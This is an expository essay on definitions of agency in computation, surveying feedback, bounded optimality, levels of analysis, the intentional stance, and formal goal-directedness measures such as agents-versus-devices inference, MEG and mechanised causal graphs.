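# Agency and Computation: What Makes a Computational Process an Agent

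## Agents, programs and the behaviour they produce

An agent is a system that selects its outputs to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A computation is a process that transforms inputs into outputs by rule. People are the usual example of agents and pocket calculators of things that compute, but the two categories overlap. A chess program only follows rules, yet the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to win. Researchers in control theory, artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophy have long asked how these two descriptions are related. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. The distinction is useful, but an artificial agent does both, since it pursues whatever goal it has by executing a program.

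The modern form of the question comes from wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between the current state and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two extended the idea from machines to animals and people. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully because signals from the target correct its course, whereas a clock does not because its orderly motion has no final condition to reach. Purpose in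 this sense requires no future cause, so a fully deterministic machine can have one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the definition is vague. Ferreira (2026) adds in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that feedback explains how a system steers towards a target, but not why that target matters rather than another.

### The loop between a system and its environment

Later theory still separates a system from its surroundings but no longer requires feedback from a goal. The system receives observations from its environment, which is everything outside a chosen boundary, and returns actions. The actions change the state of the environment, and the new state determines the next observation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses the example of an automated mail sorter. Its observations are images of handwritten or printed addresses, its actions send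 letters to bins, and its environment includes the letter feeder and the bins.

A policy is a rule π that gives an action, π(*h*) = *a*, for each possible history *h* of observations so far, including histories that never occur. If the system behaves randomly, the policy gives a probability for each action instead. An environment *E* consists of a set of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the system observes. A policy and an environment together generate a history of states. A utility function *U* scores this history, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the score is the value of the policy, *V*(π, *E*). If the designer does not know which environment the system will meet, *V* becomes an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A reward function is similar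 but scores single steps.

Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, which for the mail sorter means accurate sorting with few rejected letters and no jams. Some agents explicitly represent their utility function, but the definition does not require this. A sorter could do excellent work without any internal state that stands for "no jams".

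The formalism therefore fits many systems. Russell and Subramanian count as an agent any physical thing that someone chooses to describe by what it perceives and does, so even a roulette wheel has a policy, which is random. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent also takes a goal as input. Its minimal agent is a goal-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *h*; ψ), which gives the probability of each action *a* given the history *h* and a goal ψ. Two numbers measure the agent's competence. The failure rate δ limits how far its probability of success may fall below the best achievable, and the depth *n* is the greatest goal complexity for which that limit holds. A system that meets this standard for many goals has a much better claim to be an agent than a roulette wheel does, though the standard still applies only to its behaviour.

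The loop also presupposes a boundary between agent and environment. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) accepts the common description of agents as entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, but asks what distinguishes a region of space that contains an agent from one that does not, since both obey the same physical laws. Biehl argues that labelling a fixed set of variables "agent" and the rest "environment" does not answer this, because a fixed set is too rigid to represent something that moves and that exists in only some possible histories of the world.

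### Agent function and agent program

A policy maps each history to an action but does not specify how a system chooses that action. Russell and Subramanian call this mapping the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, the computation that produces it. On their account, a physical agent consists of a machine *M* and a program *p*. At each time step, the machine takes the program, its current internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The action may be null if the program has not finished. Running *p* on *M* for every possible sequence of observations yields exactly one policy, which we can write Agent(*p*, *M*).

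Many programs can produce the same policy, and there are many policies that no program produces. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine *M* if some program running on *M* produces its actions at the right times. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which requires only that some program eventually return the answer.

A small maze shows how much the programs behind one behaviour can differ. From the starting square a corridor runs two squares north to a junction. The left branch goes one square west and then one square north, where it ends. The right branch is its mirror image. The exit is on the last square of the left branch. Before setting out, the system receives a plan of the maze with the exit marked, and at every square it observes which of three sides (left, ahead and right) are open. Consider three programs for getting out:

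- A lookup table stores one action for each history that arises on the way to this exit. It has four entries: forward, forward, left, right.
- A "follow the left wall" rule ignores the plan. It takes an opening on the left if there is one, otherwise goes ahead, otherwise goes right, and turns back only if all three sides are closed.
- A planner searches the plan for routes from the start to the exit and follows the shortest.

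All three programs make the same four moves in the original maze. Suppose the exit is at the end of the right branch instead, and the plan shows it there. The planner again gets out in four moves. The wall-following rule goes to the end of the left branch, turns back, and gets out in eight. The table has no entry for a history that begins with the new plan, so the program that uses it does nothing. The programs therefore have different policies, because a policy also covers mazes the system has not been run in.

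A designer could remove even that difference between the table and the planner by running the planner on every plan and every history and storing the answers, but the table would be very large. Three sides that may each be open or closed give eight possible observations, so even leaving the plans aside, a table for every history of up to ten observations needs about 1.2 billion entries. Within its range, the table would make the same moves as the planner but compute nothing beyond looking up an entry. For this reason, philosophers have used such tables to argue against defining mental capacities by behaviour alone.

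### The best program and the best action

In a large enough maze, the planner would still be searching when time ran out, even though it looks like the most rational of the three programs. Russell and Subramanian drew their distinction between function and program to deal with this problem. Perfect rationality, the classical ideal in economics and philosophy, means following the policy π with the greatest *V*(π, *E*) among all policies, whether or not any machine could produce it. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position but lose on time. Its policy would be bad despite the correct moves, because the clock is one of the observations a good policy must respond to.

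An agent that works out how much to deliberate before each decision must spend computation on that choice too, often more than the original decision requires. Russell and Subramanian instead apply the standard of optimality to the program as a whole. A program *p* is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine *M* can run has a higher *V*(Agent(*p*, *M*), *E*). At least one such program always exists, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold two to the power of about 67 million programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess, even if nobody can identify it.

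Their worked example is much smaller. A machine has three decision procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2, the middling one takes 5 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.7. At the deadline, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has completed. If the deadline is fixed at 6 seconds, the best program runs only the middling procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the slow procedure alone finishes before it 30 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.21. Running the quick procedure and then the middling one yields 0.2 half the time and 0.5 another 30 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 0.25. No other sequence does better, so the best program can leave out the slow procedure even though it recommends the best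 action.

Bounded optimality descends from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, on which real decision-makers "satisfice", or stop at a solution that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian thought that Simon's approach described such decision-makers well but gave no general account of how best to design one. Their proofs cover only very simple agents, and a program that is optimal on one machine may be poor on another. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) draws on bounded optimality for systems whose stock of programs, learned parameters and unfinished computations changes over time. In such systems, a saved result can make it possible to reach a target that the same amount of work would not have reached before. Resource-rational analysis, a related approach, includes a penalty for thinking in the utility function itself. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural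 Causal Decision Processes* (2026), some AI safety researchers have adopted it because the people whose preferences an AI system should serve have limited cognitive abilities.

The internal workings of a bounded-optimal program need not resemble rational deliberation. On a machine with too little memory to store a map of the maze, the wall-following rule might well be the best program available. Good performance is therefore uncertain evidence of planning, and the strength of that evidence depends on the machine and the range of tasks.

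### Goals above mechanisms

If many programs can produce the same behaviour, a description in terms of goals must leave out some of the mechanism. Two accounts of how such descriptions do this, one from the study of vision and one from AI, have shaped most later discussion.

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what we expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register uses Arabic numerals and carries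 digits from right to left. At the hardware level, it consists of wires and transistors, though a child doing sums on paper may follow the same algorithm. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, with a wide choice at each.

Marr's algorithm corresponds to the agent program and the hardware to the machine. The computational level is harder to place because, despite its name, it concerns the problem that a computation solves rather than its steps. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates this level with the mapping from inputs to outputs, which would make it the same as a policy. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) stresses that a computational-level theory must also explain why the function suits the task. The second reading fits Marr's cash register example better. The difference matters here because a mapping alone contains no goal, and explaining why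 a policy is appropriate requires an environment and something like a utility function.

The levels of analysis have changed over time. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels. An earlier version by Tomaso Poggio and Werner Reichardt put the organism's behaviour at the top, where Marr insisted on computation. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning and evolution above the others, arguing that engineers can now train a machine to recognise objects without knowing what algorithm it ends up using. For large language models, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) starts its computational-level analysis from the training objective, such as predicting the next word or word fragment. That is a reasonable place to start, but the objective describes what training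 selected for, and the trained network need not represent it.

Engineers describe computers at several levels, from devices and circuits up to logic and programs. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) proposed one more level above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge, and its behaviour follows a single law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People ordinarily predict each other this way. Someone who says "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" is predicting what the mechanic will do without any theory of his brain. Newell's proposal is closely related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational.

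Newell defined knowledge by its function, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. In full, this knowledge would be a table pairing every goal and situation with an action, and for any interesting agent the table would be infinite. A real system must generate the entries as it needs them, and the program level describes how it does so. Newell also conceded that the knowledge level is radically incomplete. It can reliably predict that people will find their own bedrooms, but it is poor at predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up. When goals conflict, it may predict nothing. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors, one leading to his death and the other to marriage with her rival. A complete list of what she knows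 and wants would not determine which door she indicates.

Newell nevertheless insisted that the levels of a computer system are features of the world and "not just a point of view". He argued that a level describes only a special class of systems. An arbitrary arrangement of electronic parts cannot be described as a logic circuit, and likewise not everything has a knowledge level. This is in tension with a definition of knowledge that starts from what an observer can ascribe.

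### The question and five answers

These distinctions divide the original question into three. What makes a computation an agent, given that every system in the loop has a policy and that we cannot infer the program from the policy? How do an agent's goals relate to its program, which may represent them, as the planner represents the exit, or may only happen to serve them, as the wall-following rule does? What does the answer let us predict and control? Someone who has only watched all three programs leave the maze by the left branch cannot tell that they will behave differently when the exit moves. Engineers who test an AI system under a limited range of conditions face the same difficulty.

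Writers have given five main answers to the question of what makes a system an agent. The first is that agency is a useful description, and a system is an agent to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. The second is that agency is a causal pattern, in which a system acts as it does because of the effects of its actions and would act differently if those effects changed. The third is that agency is a kind of internal algorithm, so the program must contain a world model, a way of finding plans and a representation of what the agent values. The fourth identifies the agent with the computation itself, which the physical world runs, perhaps in several places at once. Finally, some philosophers and biologists hold that computation is never enough and that agency also requires something else, such as a living body that must keep itself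 in existence.

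## The view that agency is a useful description

The first of the five views holds that a system is an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts its behaviour better, or with less effort, than describing its mechanism does. Dennett (1971) gave the view its classic form in *Intentional Systems*, which describes three strategies, or stances, that someone playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move. A player taking the physical stance traces the electrical signals through the machine by the laws of physics, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables. A player taking the design stance ignores the materials and works through the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. A player taking the intentional stance assumes that the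 computer is rational and looks for the best move given its goals and information.

Each stance is easier to use than the one before but can fail in more ways. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program has a weakness and picks a poor move. But the intentional stance saves the player a great deal of work. Dennett (1981) noted in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Assuming that the program is rational therefore rules out most moves, even when it does not single out one.

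Dennett concluded from such successes that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He excluded a lectern, even though we could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by describing it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. His reason was that this description yields no prediction we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to match.

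McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, have since proved that the problem is general. In their framework, a goal is an event that may occur in an imagined environment, and a system counts as rational if its policy makes the event as likely as possible. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if the event is certain to happen whatever the system does, then any behaviour is optimal. Since every system can be described as an agent, the view can distinguish agents only by how useful the description is.

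On this view, agency comes in degrees because usefulness does. A thermostat is near the bottom of the scale. We can say it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states have little to do with heat in particular. Dennett imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit the device, until only one interpretation of its states remained practical. He held that the device does not suddenly acquire real beliefs at any point in this process.

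### Agents and devices

Measuring the usefulness of an intentional description requires a rival description and a way to score both. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) leaves the design stance aside and compares two hypotheses about a system whose inputs and outputs can be observed. The system is either a device, best described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or an agent, best described by the function it optimises. A falling stone is a device, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent on this approach, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win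 at Go" is short. It counts as one even though it only reacts to the current position, and can play well without searching ahead.

The first step is to assemble a set of possible devices. Each device *d* gives some probability to the outputs *y* that the system produced in response to its inputs *x*, and each has a prior weight *w* that reflects how plausible it was before the observations. The weighted sum is the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device:

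*M*<sub>device</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> · *d*(*y* | *x*)

The second step does the same for agents, using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high reward under a given reward function, while the inverse method looks for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a weakness of the classical version, which assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Orseau and colleagues allowed for mistakes. For each candidate goal, they calculated the best actions at every step and assumed that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and a worse action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they averaged over all its values from 0 to 1, and then over the goals.

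Suppose a system makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and each move has one best direction for reaching a red balloon. If the system makes the best move all ten times, the probability of those moves, averaged over ε, is 1/11 under the hypothesis that its goal is the red balloon. With four equally weighted goals, their probability under the agent hypothesis as a whole is at least 1/44. Under random choice, it is less than one in a million. A single wrong move would reduce the 1/11 to 1/330, so mistakes count against a goal without ruling it out.

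The last step is Bayes' rule. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is

*P*(agent | *y*, *x*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any one balloon as its goal. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible contexts. The device model starts with all four moves equally likely in each context. If the triangle has made the same move on all *k* earlier occasions in that context, the model gives that move a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 4) the next time.

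Each result below is a negative log likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gives to the moves. The results are in nats, and lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
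| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The odds that the system is an agent are *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the gap between the columns. For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the gap is 6.85 nats, so the odds are *e*<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds are still nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient journey there is strong evidence of a goal.

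Pure guesswork gives a baseline for these scores of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per move. Guessing the 25 circling moves would score 34.7 nats, so the agent description, at 37.48, is worse than guessing. Guessing the random moves would score 138.6 nats, which is better than both hypotheses. The method still gives a probability of 0.92 that the random system is a device, because it compares only these two descriptions and the device model fits slightly less badly. A high probability of "device" is therefore not always evidence that a system reacts by rule.

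The wall-following result also needs some caution. Orseau and colleagues report a posterior that implies a gap of 17.24 nats, but their two scores differ by 25.46. Even the smaller gap favours "device" by about 30 million to one. More importantly, the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, which someone might say is what the system wants. Orseau and colleagues argue informally that a simple rule for turning at walls makes such a desire unnecessary, but the experiment did not test this.

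The system that changed target shows how much the result depends on which kinds of agent are considered. It headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. If an agent must keep a single goal throughout, the agent score for this run is 92.14, and "device" scores much better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed an agent to switch goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so switches become rarer over time. The agent score fell to 30.30, which was better than the "device" score by 34 nats. The second model is more realistic, because people change their minds in the middle of a task, but the system's behaviour was the same in both cases.

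The choice of prior causes a deeper difficulty. Ideally, the possible devices would include every computable one, each with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior for a general theory of prediction. But a general programming language can also express a planner, so by the invariance theorem we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed interpreter, code that takes a goal and works out the best actions. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2<sup>*c*</sup> to 1, however long we watch.

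One remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises computing time, including any time a device spends planning. This greatly weakens the theorem but creates the opposite problem. Agent descriptions still incur no penalty for planning, so if every device can also be described as an agent, everything may look like one. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, from 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>, though the theory doesn't determine how large the correction should be. They accept that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

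### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a particular goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG applies to causal models, which represent a situation as a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. A variable is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing it optimises that function.

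This requires a model of how an imperfect optimiser behaves. For every level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. Randomness here means entropy, and the purpose of maximising it is to assume nothing about the system except how well it does. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, these policies form a family with a single parameter β:

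π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) stands for the utility to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, adjusted for the randomness of later choices. If β is zero, the policy is completely random. As β grows, it settles on the best actions, and a negative β favours the worst ones. MEG is the predictive success of the best-fitting member of the family, minus the success of random guessing among *k* actions:

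MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

The symbol E<sub>π</sub> means an average over what the system actually does under its policy π.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because it makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because MEG measures how far the outcome is from chance,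 whether it is good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance would distinguish the two.

They prove that doubling every utility, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged, which is not true if one simply inserts a utility function into earlier maximum-entropy methods. They also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect, and that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in how the system pursues the intermediate outcome.

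Often nobody knows what a system's goal might be. The observer then chooses a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese, and MEG is the highest score any function in the class achieves. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the class by a neural network and adjust the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

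They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts at the top left and must reach the top right without going over the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it an extra square towards the edge. The first experiment varied how often the policy took a random action. At 10 per cent, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward function and 26.1 for an unknown one. At 90 per cent, both were close to zero. The large difference at 10 per cent probably arises because MEG's imperfect optimisers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else.

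The second experiment used optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the overall fall by noting that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. When the utility function was unknown, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because each policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to pursue a narrower target. With a single goal square, this score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. The measure takes the best function in the class, so the search had presumably missed a better one.

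MEG departs from the original idea by using random guessing as its baseline, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared the goal with a description of the mechanism. A high score therefore shows that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, which a simple rule might also do. MEG would give the lectern the highest possible score for a desire to stay put if its options were "stay" and "move". MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. The observer has to choose outcomes outside the system, and a poor choice can hide a real goal.

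Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take this point further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, though some of their counterexamples are weak. They object that a wandering mouse is indistinguishable from one that pursues its goal in a grid with no cheese, or in one where every path leads into a black hole. If the model gives every path the same utility, however, MEG is zero for both mice, which seems right. Their objection about the grain of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and the measure cannot distinguish these goals until someone varies the situation. They also consider two mice that each react to the other's decisions. This creates a loop in the causal model, and the calculations needed to resolve it grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

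### The objection from the observer's ignorance

If calling something an agent is just a useful way to predict it, then agency may seem to depend on how little the observer knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting a warm room. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who understand people as completely as engineers understand thermostats. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and forecast the closing prices without supposing that a broker wants anything. We would then seem to be agents only to observers as limited as ourselves. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about formal measures, which in their view indicate only how well a chosen model fits a system.

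Dennett replied that such Martians would be missing something objective. They might predict the exact finger movements with which a broker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but a list of particle positions would not show them that countless other movements, or even a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who both hear Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating many other things, such as how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success would seem like magic to the Martian, which lacks the concepts of belief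 and desire.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, strengthened the argument by using data compression. A picture of five black bars on a white background might be made of 900 dots, each black or white. A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If a quarter of the dots are then flipped at random, the bars are still a real pattern, because an ideal code can describe the bars and the exceptions in roughly 730 bits plus a short preamble. If half the dots are flipped, no description is shorter than the full list on average, and the pattern is gone. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

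In his main example, the observer knows everything needed to predict what will happen. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. Patterns on the grid can also form a general-purpose computer, about ten trillion cells in size, that runs a chess program. An observer who recognises the program can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray debris may damage the computer, but it takes vastly less work.

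This answers the simple form of the objection, because whether a short description exists does not depend on an observer's knowledge or computing power, even though the description's usefulness to that observer does. The invariance theorem, which was a problem for separating agents from devices, supports this answer. A Martian with unlimited computing power who looked for the shortest program that reproduces a good chess player's moves might well find one that contains the rules of chess, a search procedure and the goal of checkmate, even though the Martian could predict the moves without the goal.

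Another way to reduce the observer's role is to avoid comparing predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with beliefs about hidden features of an environment and with optimal action towards a goal. For a given system and decision problem, the answer does not depend on anyone's computing power. But McGregor and colleagues point out that the conditions for reading a system's states as consistent beliefs are fairly weak, and that a system can have more than one such reading. Dennett likewise allowed that two different patterns of belief and desire might fit the same person equally well, with no further fact by which to choose between them.

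We can also know that a pattern is real without knowing what produces it. Dennett considered it beyond doubt that people's behaviour follows a pattern of beliefs and desires, but he thought it plausible but unproven that a matching pattern exists in their brains. A lookup table with the same policy as a planner would show the same pattern in its behaviour. Predicting how a system will respond to new conditions may therefore require knowing more than the pattern in its behaviour.

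The stockbroker example depends on what would have happened if the broker had dialled differently, so it involves more than a compact record of what did happen. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions under which the system runs, but a goal that predicts behaviour well in those conditions may predict it poorly in others. In the maze, the wall-following rule looks as if it is heading for the exit until someone moves the exit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes of this kind could separate the goals a system has from those that only happen to match its behaviour.

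## The view that agency is a causal pattern

On the second view, a system is an agent if it behaves as it does because of what its behaviour brings about. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used this idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

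The rock is a problem for any method that scores only what a system actually does, because the rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues add that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices fails for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because no description of a goal could be shorter than a description of the choice itself.

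### Causal graphs and mechanisms

Like MEG, the definition uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse has a probability *p* = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*, where *D* is the mouse's choice, *X* is its position, and *U* is its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

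An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves everything else to run as usual. Seeing the mouse on the right-hand square is evidence that it chose to go right. If we put it there ourselves, its position is no evidence about its choice, though it still affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Experimenters can use this asymmetry to find which way an arrow in the causal graph points. But the graph is the same for a mouse that wants the cheese and one that turns right out of habit, so to distinguish them we have to change how the variables depend on one another.

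Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each variable in the graph, representing the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for the mouse's position is *p*, the one for its utility is *q*, and the one for its choice is its decision rule, π. They call the result a mechanised causal graph, a variant of a model from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Most causal models assume that mechanisms are independent, but a mechanised causal graph allows arrows between them.

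The mouse gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* falls to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but *p* falls to 0.25, because the ice will then usually carry it the wrong way. The graph for this mouse therefore has arrows from *p* and *q* to π, which the graph for the habitual mouse lacks.

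These arrows seem to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it slides or finds the cheese. They exist because the mouse plays the game repeatedly and learns from earlier trials. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can discover the change and adapt, whereas an intervention on an ordinary variable applies only to one trial after the mouse has finished learning. The arrow from *q* to π summarises how the usual location of the cheese affected earlier rewards, which then shaped the mouse's present rule.

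### From experiments to an influence diagram

The discovery algorithm starts by finding the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies one of the pair, and checks whether the other responds. This reveals that the mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them it cares about for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter cuts connections in the graph. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* terminal if it meets two conditions:

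- The mechanism of *V* still responds when *W* no longer affects any other variable, so *W* matters for its own sake.
- The mechanism of *V* stops responding when *V* itself no longer affects anything, so *V* was adapting for the sake of its effects.

The arrow from *q* to π is terminal because *U* affects no other variable, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut. The arrow from *p* to π is not terminal, because a mouse that got cheese regardless of its position would stop adapting to the ice. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would also have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved.

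A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms. In the mouse example, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is a chance variable. Removing the mechanisms leaves an influence diagram, which shows what an agent chooses and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence.

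Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. If a person and a robot share a utility function, the algorithm incorrectly identifies them as one agent. It also checks only whether a decision rule responds to such changes. Like MEG, it therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that avoids the cheese from one that seeks it.

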